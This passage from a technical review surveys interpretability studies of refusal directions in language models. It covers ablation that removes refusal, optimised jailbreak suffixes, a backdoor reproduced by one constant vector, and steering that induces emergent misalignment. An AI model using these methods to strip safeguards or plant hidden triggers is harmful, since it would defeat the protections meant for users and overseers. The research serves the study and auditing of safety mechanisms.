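The altered Llama-3 8B still repeated one of its own refusal sentences when Arditi and colleagues asked it to, so ablation was not just blocking stock phrases.

To test whether the vector was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added it at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. On the prompts used to choose the direction, the average log-odds that an answer would start with a typical refusal token was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, or a probability above 99.9%. In Llama-3 70B it was 0.13, or about 53%, so that model only just met the requirement.

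Arditi and colleagues measured the general capabilities of models they had permanently edited to remove the refusal direction, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it at run time. On most benchmarks, scores fell by less than 1% on average. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, was the only benchmark on which all 13 models did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

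Arditi and colleagues could recognise refusals in each model family by just one or two opening tokens, such as the "I" in "I cannot". That fits Labunets's account, but testing it would require a model whose refusals begin in more varied ways, and the set includes none.

The same paper contains evidence that refusal does not depend on this direction alone. Llama 2 comes with a default system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of 159 test requests, compared with 79.9% without it. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The prompt could evidently still prevent harmful answers after the refusal direction was removed, although the score does not distinguish refusals from harmless evasions. The same prompt had little effect on an edited Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 75.5% of requests with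 it and 79.2% with Qwen's own minimal prompt.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The model refused almost every harmful instruction used to compute the refusal direction. The difference in means therefore mixes recognising that a request is harmful with declining to answer it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near those it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template text, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared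 it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, they reported a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two, so the directions were nearly perpendicular.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

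The first result is persuasive because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal, so the harmfulness direction must do something other than push the model towards refusal words. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. "No" is a refusal word, so a push towards it could hide a change in judgement. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a harmful request for which adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". In a discussion of the paper, they accept that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens directly.

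Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely in place. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector that reads this signal from Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for the purpose. The fine-tuning method in *HARC* (2026) couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, with the aim of making the model refuse more reliably when it recognises harm.

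### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. One covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

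In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between refusal directions for different categories were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise does not explain these low cosines, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. Topic may explain some of them. Prompts about hate speech and prompts with missing information differ in much more than the reason for refusing, and a difference in means captures all of these differences.

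The directions had much more similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. They made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of this comes from the method, which adds the same vector on every prompt and so pushes all of them towards refusal. At these strengths, there is little room left for differences to show. When Joad and colleagues tested weaker settings, the directions for incomplete and unsupported requests took effect more gradually but followed broadly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Qwen 7B was a partial exception, because the direction for incomplete requests left its refusal rates near their starting level of 50%, at 50% for harmful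 requests and 47% for harmless ones.

The choice of direction had a larger effect on how a model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal of a harmful request cited the model's own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals expressed confusion about what the user meant. With the general safety direction, all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in the other models. In Qwen, 64% of the responses under the first direction cited safety instead.

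Ablation gave different results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing, for six of the 11 categories and for a direction built from a mixture of all 11.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crimes and torts | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
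| Treating the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Over-refusal | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A simple model shows why a mixture might work so much better. Suppose each category's direction combines a core direction u, which all categories share, with a specific direction w_i that is perpendicular to u and to the other specific directions:

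v_i = √p · u + √(1−p) · w_i.

The cosine between any two categories is then p. If p is 0.5, ablating one category's direction from an activation that points along u leaves half of the core component. Averaging 11 such directions preserves u and shrinks the parts specific to each category, so ablating the average leaves about 8% of the core component. Real categories are less evenly spaced, since the safety categories lie closer to one another than to the rest, but the calculation shows that categories can share a strong common component even when their cosines are near 0.5.

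It also suggests why the general safety direction did so badly in Llama-3 8B, where Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal. Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from a mixture of three datasets and chose the most effective of many candidates. The individual transfer figures still need replication. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories unrelated to safety. This result is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table.

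They used sparse autoencoders to look for the core more directly. These rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small group of features recurred across categories, including some associated with illegal or prohibited content. Many others appeared in only one or a few categories, such as those for legal disclaimers or for short replies saying that the model does not understand. On this account, each category's direction combines shared features that influence whether the model refuses with more specific features that influence how it does so.

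Steering with the top ten features of each category supports this account better in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, steering with the features for help with crimes raised refusal of harmless requests from 50% to 98%, but refusal of harmful requests only from 50% to 59%. The analysis also uses activations from only one token, just before the answer starts, so it may miss differences between categories that exist earlier in the prompt.

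### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found multiple directions even for refusals of harmful requests alone. They used optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that suppress refusal when ablated and cause it when added, with little effect on harmless prompts. The drop in TruthfulQA scores was on average 40% smaller with these directions than with the difference in means. Part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore probably came from removing other information in their direction, not from removing refusal.

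Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to b_N contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0.

Unlike a subspace, a cone excludes negative multiples of its basis directions, such as −b₁, which would work against refusal if added during steering. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

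A model can have a cone of working directions even if refusal has only one mechanism. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when the sum of two components, x + y, is at least 5, and a harmful request produces (3, 3). Removing either component lowers the sum to 3, which prevents the refusal. Starting from (0, 0), adding 5 along either axis triggers one. Every non-negative mixture of the two directions also passes both the removal and addition tests, so the working directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the later layer responds only to the sum.

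Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer considered. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no improvement.

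That is good evidence for more than one route to refusal, with two reservations. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. Also, the model may rarely use a direction found by optimisation. To address this second concern, they optimised prompt suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and the model then gave harmful answers 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the result is little evidence about ordinary prompts because the suffixes were optimised for this purpose.

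The gain from removing several directions together also strengthens the doubt about how much varied refusal openings would protect a model.

### Why one direction can be enough

A single direction can switch refusal off if all the features that trigger refusal feed one later signal. There may be many such features, which help the model to recognise a weapon request, a scam or a harmful request disguised as fiction. Removing the shared signal would prevent refusal whatever the features detected, and adding it would cause refusal even when they detected nothing. The direction would then pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency, however many dimensions the model used earlier to recognise harmful requests.

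Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of such an arrangement in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those afterwards, and used the SVD to find the main directions of change. In the first ten layers, one direction accounted for most of the change from supervised training. The number of directions needed to account for most of it then rose, peaking around layer 20.

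The largest direction at each of the later layers predicted refusal well, and removing the one at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's refusals. Smaller directions had narrower roles. At layer 14, one responded to hypothetical and fictional framing and another to role-play. Removing the sixth-largest direction at that layer made the model stop refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it could still refuse the others. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions together, without directly altering the largest one, the activation along the largest one still changed and refusal fell. They studied extra training on a model that already refused, using a narrow set of jailbreaks, so the original refusal training may have produced something different.

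A direction can therefore control refusal effectively without capturing the whole mechanism behind it. For robustness, that control may be all that matters, because someone who can edit a model's activations or weights does not need to understand everything that feeds into refusal. An auditor needs to understand more of the mechanism, because the altered model that could no longer refuse one family of jailbreaks would pass a check that looked only for a working dominant direction.

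### What ablation says about training

How a finished model responds to ablation depends on the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning. In a simplified model, the strength of refusal is w × s, where s is the activation's component along the refusal direction and w is how strongly later layers respond to it. Fine-tuning could produce a strength of 5 by raising w from 0 to 1 if pretraining had already given harmful requests s = 5, or by raising s from 0 to 5 if later layers already had w = 1. Ablation reduces the strength from 5 to 0 in both cases, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning changed w or s.

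In four pairs of base and chat models, Arditi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the base model's activations and the chat model's refusal direction. It was already high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, before any refusal training. This favours the view that fine-tuning taught later layers to act on a distinction the model could already make. It is also compatible with Labunets's finding that ablating such a direction in a base model has almost no effect, since a direction can track harm without yet causing refusals. However, similar cosines do not prove that the direction has the same function in both models, and how later layers respond to it still has to be measured separately.

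The directions that training changes can also differ from the one that works best for ablation. Pan and colleagues searched the first 100 directions of change at each layer for the one that best predicted refusal. The directions they found were nearly orthogonal to the difference in means, but some predicted refusal almost as well as it did.

A failed ablation can also mislead if the model has a second way to refuse. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress others.

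## Testing whether changing one behaviour changes others

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction barely changed most models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. Those tests did not measure whether the altered models flattered users more or judged moral questions differently. If different behaviours share directions, such side effects should be common.

Sharma and colleagues looked for side effects in six released models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that different behaviours share internal representations, but every comparison was between categories of a single behaviour.

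### The subspace method

The main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against platform policy. Each request comes with three alternative instructions. The first is to be as helpful as possible and comply, the second is to follow safety policies strictly, and the third, which Sharma and colleagues used for testing, is to answer "according to safety policies". All three require the model to start its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY.

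The contrast vector for each request is the difference between the last token's activations under the first two instructions. Sharma and colleagues then subtracted the average contrast vector from each one. Unlike the refusal direction, their subspaces therefore describe how the contrast varies across requests.

The next step was to find the directions that separate refusing from complying. Sharma and colleagues measured the model's preference by the decision margin,

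μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

They pooled the contrast vectors from all five categories, found the main directions of variation, and picked the two that correlated most strongly with μ as the decision directions. They removed these from each category's contrast vectors, kept the two strongest remaining directions as that category's subspace, and computed the overlap between the categories' subspaces.

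To test for side effects, they ablated one category's subspace while the model answered requests from another category, and recorded the change in the average margin. A change of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of REFUSE against COMPLY by about 2.7, and a change of 4 by about 55. For this test they used the subspaces from before they removed the decision directions.

After Sharma and colleagues removed the decision directions, the average overlap between categories over the last 12 layers was 0.667 in Llama-3 8B, 0.266 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.332 in Mistral 7B, compared with about 0.0005 by chance. They had expected the decision directions to make the categories look more alike than they are. As expected, removing them lowered the overlap in Llama, from 0.833, but it slightly raised the overlap in Gemma and Mistral, from 0.246 and 0.301.

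The side effects were almost as large as the intended effects. Ablating a category's subspace in Llama changed the margin for that category by 4.06 on average and for the other categories by 3.71. The averages were 5.03 and 4.73 in Gemma, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral. The ratios of 147 to 319 between real and random subspaces are for a category's own margin. The same calculation for the other categories gives roughly 140 to 285, against the same weak random control.

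Using two dimensions contributed to the poor selectivity. At one layer of Gemma, ablating a one-dimensional subspace changed the target category's margin by 2.1 and the other categories' margins by 1.2. Ablating a three-dimensional subspace changed the target category's margin by 4.2 and the others by 5.1.

### Why the effects are asymmetric

The table shows the change in margin at the eighth layer from the end of Gemma 2 9B. Negative numbers mean less refusal.

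| Ablated subspace | Harmful requests | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

Ablating the policy subspace lowers the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, but ablating the harmful subspace lowers the margin for policy requests by only 0.21. This asymmetry seems to arise because ablating some subspaces has a larger effect on every category of request. Ablating the harmful subspace has little effect even on harmful requests, and ablating any given subspace changes the margin by nearly the same amount for every category. The choice of subspace accounts for about 99% of the variance among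 the table's 25 values. Sharma and colleagues instead describe some categories as "upstream control points" whose influence spreads to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation h, ablating a subspace with basis B changes the margin by approximately

Δμ ≈ −g·(BBᵀh).

The change depends on how much of the activation lies in the ablated subspace and on how strongly the margin responds to that part. If g and h are similar for all requests, each ablation changes every category's margin by a similar amount. The overlap between two categories' subspaces does not appear in the formula. Overlap is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why ablating one category's subspace has a large effect on another category while the reverse ablation has almost none.

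Mistral 7B shows the same pattern. Ablating the sexual or policy subspace lowered every margin by about 15 to 18, while ablating any of the other three lowered each margin by less than 2. In Llama-3 8B, the category of the request mattered more, and refusal of copyright requests changed least whichever subspace Sharma and colleagues ablated.

The paper's explanation is that ablating a subspace has larger effects when the subspace lies at a smaller angle to the decision directions. The detailed results often contradict this. In Mistral, the deceptive subspace is the closest to the decision directions, at 34.9°, but ablating it lowered margins by only about 0.5. Ablating the sexual subspace, which is further away at 56.4°, had one of the two largest effects. In Gemma, ablating the deceptive subspace had a very large effect despite an angle of 75.2°. An appendix reports that larger angles accompanied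 stronger side effects in several of the larger models.

Overlap is also a poor predictor of the size of side effects. Its correlation with effect size was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, so it explained about 12% and 4% of the variance. Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. One likely reason for the poor prediction is that the subspaces used to calculate overlap leave out the decision directions, while the ablated subspaces include them.

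Sharma and colleagues used two further datasets to try to show that their findings generalise. One sorts harmful requests into eight categories, such as violence and cybercrime. The other covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in geography, history, mathematics, science and opinions. They did not ablate a refusal subspace and measure sycophancy, or the reverse. Their evidence therefore supports compactness, in the sense that different kinds of request lead to one choice between refusing and complying. Instructing the model to begin with one of two words probably makes the behaviour look more compact. They also tested only ablation in finished models, so the results do not show that fine-tuning one category would change the others in the same way.

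### Steering one behaviour and scoring many

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy, initiative and refusal, and computed a difference-in-means vector for each. In each of three models, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. The researchers added these vectors one at a time, at five strengths, while the model answered 96 prompts. A separate judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

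They limited the strength of each vector to the range in which the model still wrote sensible text. This matters because bad text can change many scores at once. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Its answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when they asked for the behaviours in the prompt.

Even within the sensible range, 33% to 50% of the pairs that Ong and colleagues tested showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. In ordinary text from the same models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10%, so steering evidently pushes many behaviours along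 a common axis. This axis is in the judge's scores, so it does not show that the behaviours share a direction in activation space. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

For some pairs of behaviours, the effects had opposite signs in the two directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Opposite signs occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. Cosine similarity between vectors gives the same prediction in both directions, so it cannot predict these differences. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23%.

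Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using different vectors for causing a behaviour and for detecting it. In their formula,

predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = (W v_i)·r_j,

v_i is the steering vector, W is a matrix that estimates how later layers transform it, and r_j is a probe for the second behaviour. They learned W and the probes from ordinary text, without any steering. Among the largest predicted effects, the formula gave the correct sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

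The distinction matters because two perpendicular steering vectors can each change both behaviours, with side effects of opposite sign. For a two-dimensional example, suppose W changes nothing, the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1). Adding v_A raises both behaviours by 1, while adding v_B raises B by 1 but lowers A by 1.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

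In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether perpendicular vectors prevent side effects in practice. They steered two models along the Big Five personality traits and had a judge score the results from 1 to 5. Llama-3 8B scored 3.1 points higher on openness and 3.5 points lower on neuroticism when steered towards openness than when steered away from it. After they made all five vectors perpendicular, the differences were still 2.9 and 3.0 points. For every trait in that model, the largest unintended change remained at least 83% as large as the intended one, and the text became less fluent.

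Side effects are not always this large. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous increased its carelessness by only 18% as much as its nervousness, although the two traits' vectors had a correlation of 0.60. *PERSONA* and the Big Five study used different methods and traits, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

Some interference may come from the examples researchers use to define a trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the examples meant to separate warmth from sycophancy included almost none that were warm without being sycophantic. A vector computed from such data will mix the two traits even if the model represents them separately.

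### Side effects on clearly different behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about distinct behaviours, because each behaviour in their benchmark has its own prompts and scoring method. They applied five steering methods to three models, trying separately to suppress refusal, reduce false statements and reduce social bias. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets.

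Removing refusal made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations, so this study covers the pair that Sharma and colleagues left out. In some settings, scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and accuracy on simple moral questions by up to 26%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Siu and colleagues had rejected settings that greatly altered predictions on ordinary instructions, which may have helped protect reasoning. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell steadily as steering caused larger unintended shifts in the activations.

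The side effects also differed between models. Removing refusal made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to agree with toxic statements, but Qwen2.5 7B hardly more likely. Steering against false statements moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another. If behaviours share directions, they apparently do so differently in different models, so an audit of one model may not apply to another.

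Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that changing one concept disturbs others. Side effects can also arise without any shared direction. For example, if steering makes a model begin its answer by agreeing instead of declining, the rest of the answer follows from that beginning.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the role of a shared direction more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Steering for traits such as openness changed how often six models gave harmful answers to jailbreaks. For one type of jailbreak, a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in this effect in five of the models. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in Gemma 3 4B, but they used ordinary and borderline prompts instead of jailbreaks.

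Li and colleagues then removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before adding it. The effect on harmful answers shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, whereas it should have disappeared if that component were the whole cause. The remaining effect may come from other refusal directions, or from later layers that recreate the removed component.

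## Replacing a fine-tune with one added vector

If a fine-tune changes behaviour through a single direction, adding one vector to the original model's activations should produce the same behaviour without changing the weights. This is a stricter test of sufficiency than the steering experiments in the last two sections, because the vector has to match what a particular fine-tune does, including on prompts unlike the fine-tune's training data.

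The test is informative only if the vector stays the same from prompt to prompt. If it could vary, adding the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's at each token would reproduce any fine-tune exactly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses that difference as a theoretical benchmark. The paper's practical method comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but it trains a function that can compute a different shift for each activation, so the result is not evidence that one fixed vector is enough.

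A LoRA update adds (α/r)BAx to a matrix's output, where x is the input. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the update always adds a multiple of b that depends on a·x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image models, calls this a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. At higher ranks, the direction can also vary with the input. A LoRA fine-tune therefore acts like a constant vector only if it adds the same direction for every input, and in about the same amount.

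### Fine-tunes of Gemma 3 12B

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested both claims on models that had learned something their training examples never stated. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- Risky or safe choices: the model learns to pick the risky option every time, or the safe one, without labels. The test asks it to describe its own attitude to risk.
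- Hidden cities: the model learns distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities. The test asks which city it is, and for facts about it.
- Hidden functions: the model learns the outputs of a function with a random code name. The test asks it to describe the function.
- Risk backdoor: the model learns to choose riskily when a trigger is present and safely otherwise. The test asks whether it has a backdoor.

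Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA updates on the MLPs of every layer, and separately on one MLP matrix in one layer. For risky or safe choices, training layer 22 alone worked as well as training every layer. For cities and functions it worked much better, because the all-layer models scored close to zero on the test, probably because they overfit. They then replaced only the single-layer fine-tunes with a vector, so their results do not show that one vector can replace an ordinary fine-tune of every layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks by training vectors alone, but it used a separate vector for each layer.

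Wang and colleagues recorded what the LoRA matrix added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks without a backdoor, almost every pair of additions had an absolute cosine close to 1. Pairs of random vectors in a 64-dimensional space would average about 0.1. This is good evidence that the matrix adds a single direction, but weaker evidence of how much it adds at each token, since a cosine ignores length and its absolute value also ignores sign.

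They then extracted a vector from each fine-tune, scaled it to the average length of the LoRA's additions, and added it to the original model. On hidden functions, these vectors matched the fine-tune in early layers, but varied more between runs and generalised worse. They also trained vectors directly, without changing the model's weights, and these did at least as well as LoRA on the test questions for all three tasks. Wang and colleagues added the vectors at the last token before the answer for risk, and only at the code name for cities and functions, and this choice of position may explain some of the vectors' performance.

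Their explanation is that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in answering many kinds of question. A vector that activates the concept therefore helps on the training examples and changes other answers too. The tokens whose output vectors were closest to the extracted safety vector included "cautious" and "lowering". The vector for Tokyo had no recognisable tokens near it, so the evidence for this explanation is uneven across tasks.

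### A backdoor from a constant vector

Wang and colleagues reproduced a backdoor with a single constant vector, even though the model has to behave differently when the trigger is present. They added the trained vector at the final token of every prompt, and the model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples from the training distribution, with and without the trigger.

They suggest that the vector works by changing where the final token attends. In attention, the final token's activation h produces a query, W_Q h, and every earlier token j produces a key k_j. The model compares the two to decide how much to read from token j. Leaving out rescaling, adding v changes the score to

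(W_Q(h + v))·k_j = (W_Q h)·k_j + (W_Q v)·k_j.

The last term is large only for tokens whose keys match W_Q v. Suppose ten tokens, including the trigger, start with equal scores, so each gets 10% of the attention. If v raises the trigger's score by 4, the trigger's share rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86%. If the information that attention copies from the trigger pushes the model towards risky options, the model will choose them. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches, so the shares don't change.

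To check this, Wang and colleagues added the vector but reset the final token's queries to their original values. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working. The change in queries is therefore necessary, but the experiment does not test whether the trigger token carries information that favours risk, and Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. For ordinary refusal steering, by contrast, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, froze all attention scores at their unsteered values in three models and lost only 8.83% of the steering effect. A refusal vector can work without changing attention because it pushes every prompt the same way.

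Both the LoRA fine-tune and the vector scored below the original model on the out-of-distribution test, which consisted of questions about the model's backdoor. The experiment therefore shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that it can produce knowledge of that behaviour. Wang and colleagues also left the backdoor task out of their comparison of LoRA additions, so the fine-tuned backdoor may not work by adding a constant vector. An identical shift on every prompt can still hide a conditional behaviour, which matters to auditors, including those who look for backdoors in a model's weights.

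### The same effect from different vectors

More than one direction seems able to produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same hidden function five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also had low cosine similarity with the obvious candidate, the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name.

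Vectors can have the same effect without sharing a direction, as with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. If later layers respond only to the first of three components, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is 0.1. The training method may have made such differences more likely. Each run started from a random vector of length 1. Any part of that vector that did not affect the loss would have stayed in the final one, because the runs did not use weight decay, which would have shrunk it.

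Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) formalize this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding v at a small strength α changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the derivative of each score with respect to each component of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect as long as the linear approximation holds. Because J changes with the prompt, Jv₀ would have to be zero for every prompt for the two vectors to be interchangeable on all of them.

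Their experiments are less persuasive than the argument. In Llama 3.1 8B, two sentiment vectors from different extraction methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

Cheng and colleagues have better evidence, because they traced what happens after the vector is added. They found refusal vectors by three methods, and the cosine similarities between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they then identified a circuit, a small set of connections between model components that carries at least 85% of the vector's effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit contained about 10% of the connections. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size carried less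 than 10% of the effect. They could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the three methods partly agreed on which entries mattered.

A low cosine similarity between the vectors for two datasets is therefore weak evidence against convergence, unless repeated runs on one dataset produce vectors with high cosine similarity. A better test is whether each vector produces the other's behaviour, or whether both act through the same later components.

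### Self-description and emergent misalignment

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models that can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning. One model learned to make risky economic choices, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which they get a person to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring". Each score is the share of answers in which the model described its habit correctly.

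| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors come close to the rank-1 fine-tune, but that fine-tune could also add only one direction. The comparison therefore tests whether the amount added can be constant, and it mostly can. The best vector still does worse than all-layer training in the word game. Many of the questions also ask for a one-word answer, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety. A vector that only made "risk" a more likely word would do well on them without giving the model any knowledge of itself.

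Bozoukov and colleagues looked for a shared self-awareness direction by training the same Qwen model separately on risky choices and insecure code. The model seems to have learned a separate self-description for each task. The cosines between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and vectors from one task scored only 0.10 to 0.22 on the other. The low scores are stronger evidence than the cosines because vectors can differ considerably between seeds.

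Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, applied the replacement test to a more dangerous fine-tune. They used LoRA to train six models on insecure code, ran 6,000 coding prompts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activations at each layer. They multiplied these averages by 3 and added them to the original model's activations at a few neighbouring layers (22 to 25 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B) while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. For StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

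| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
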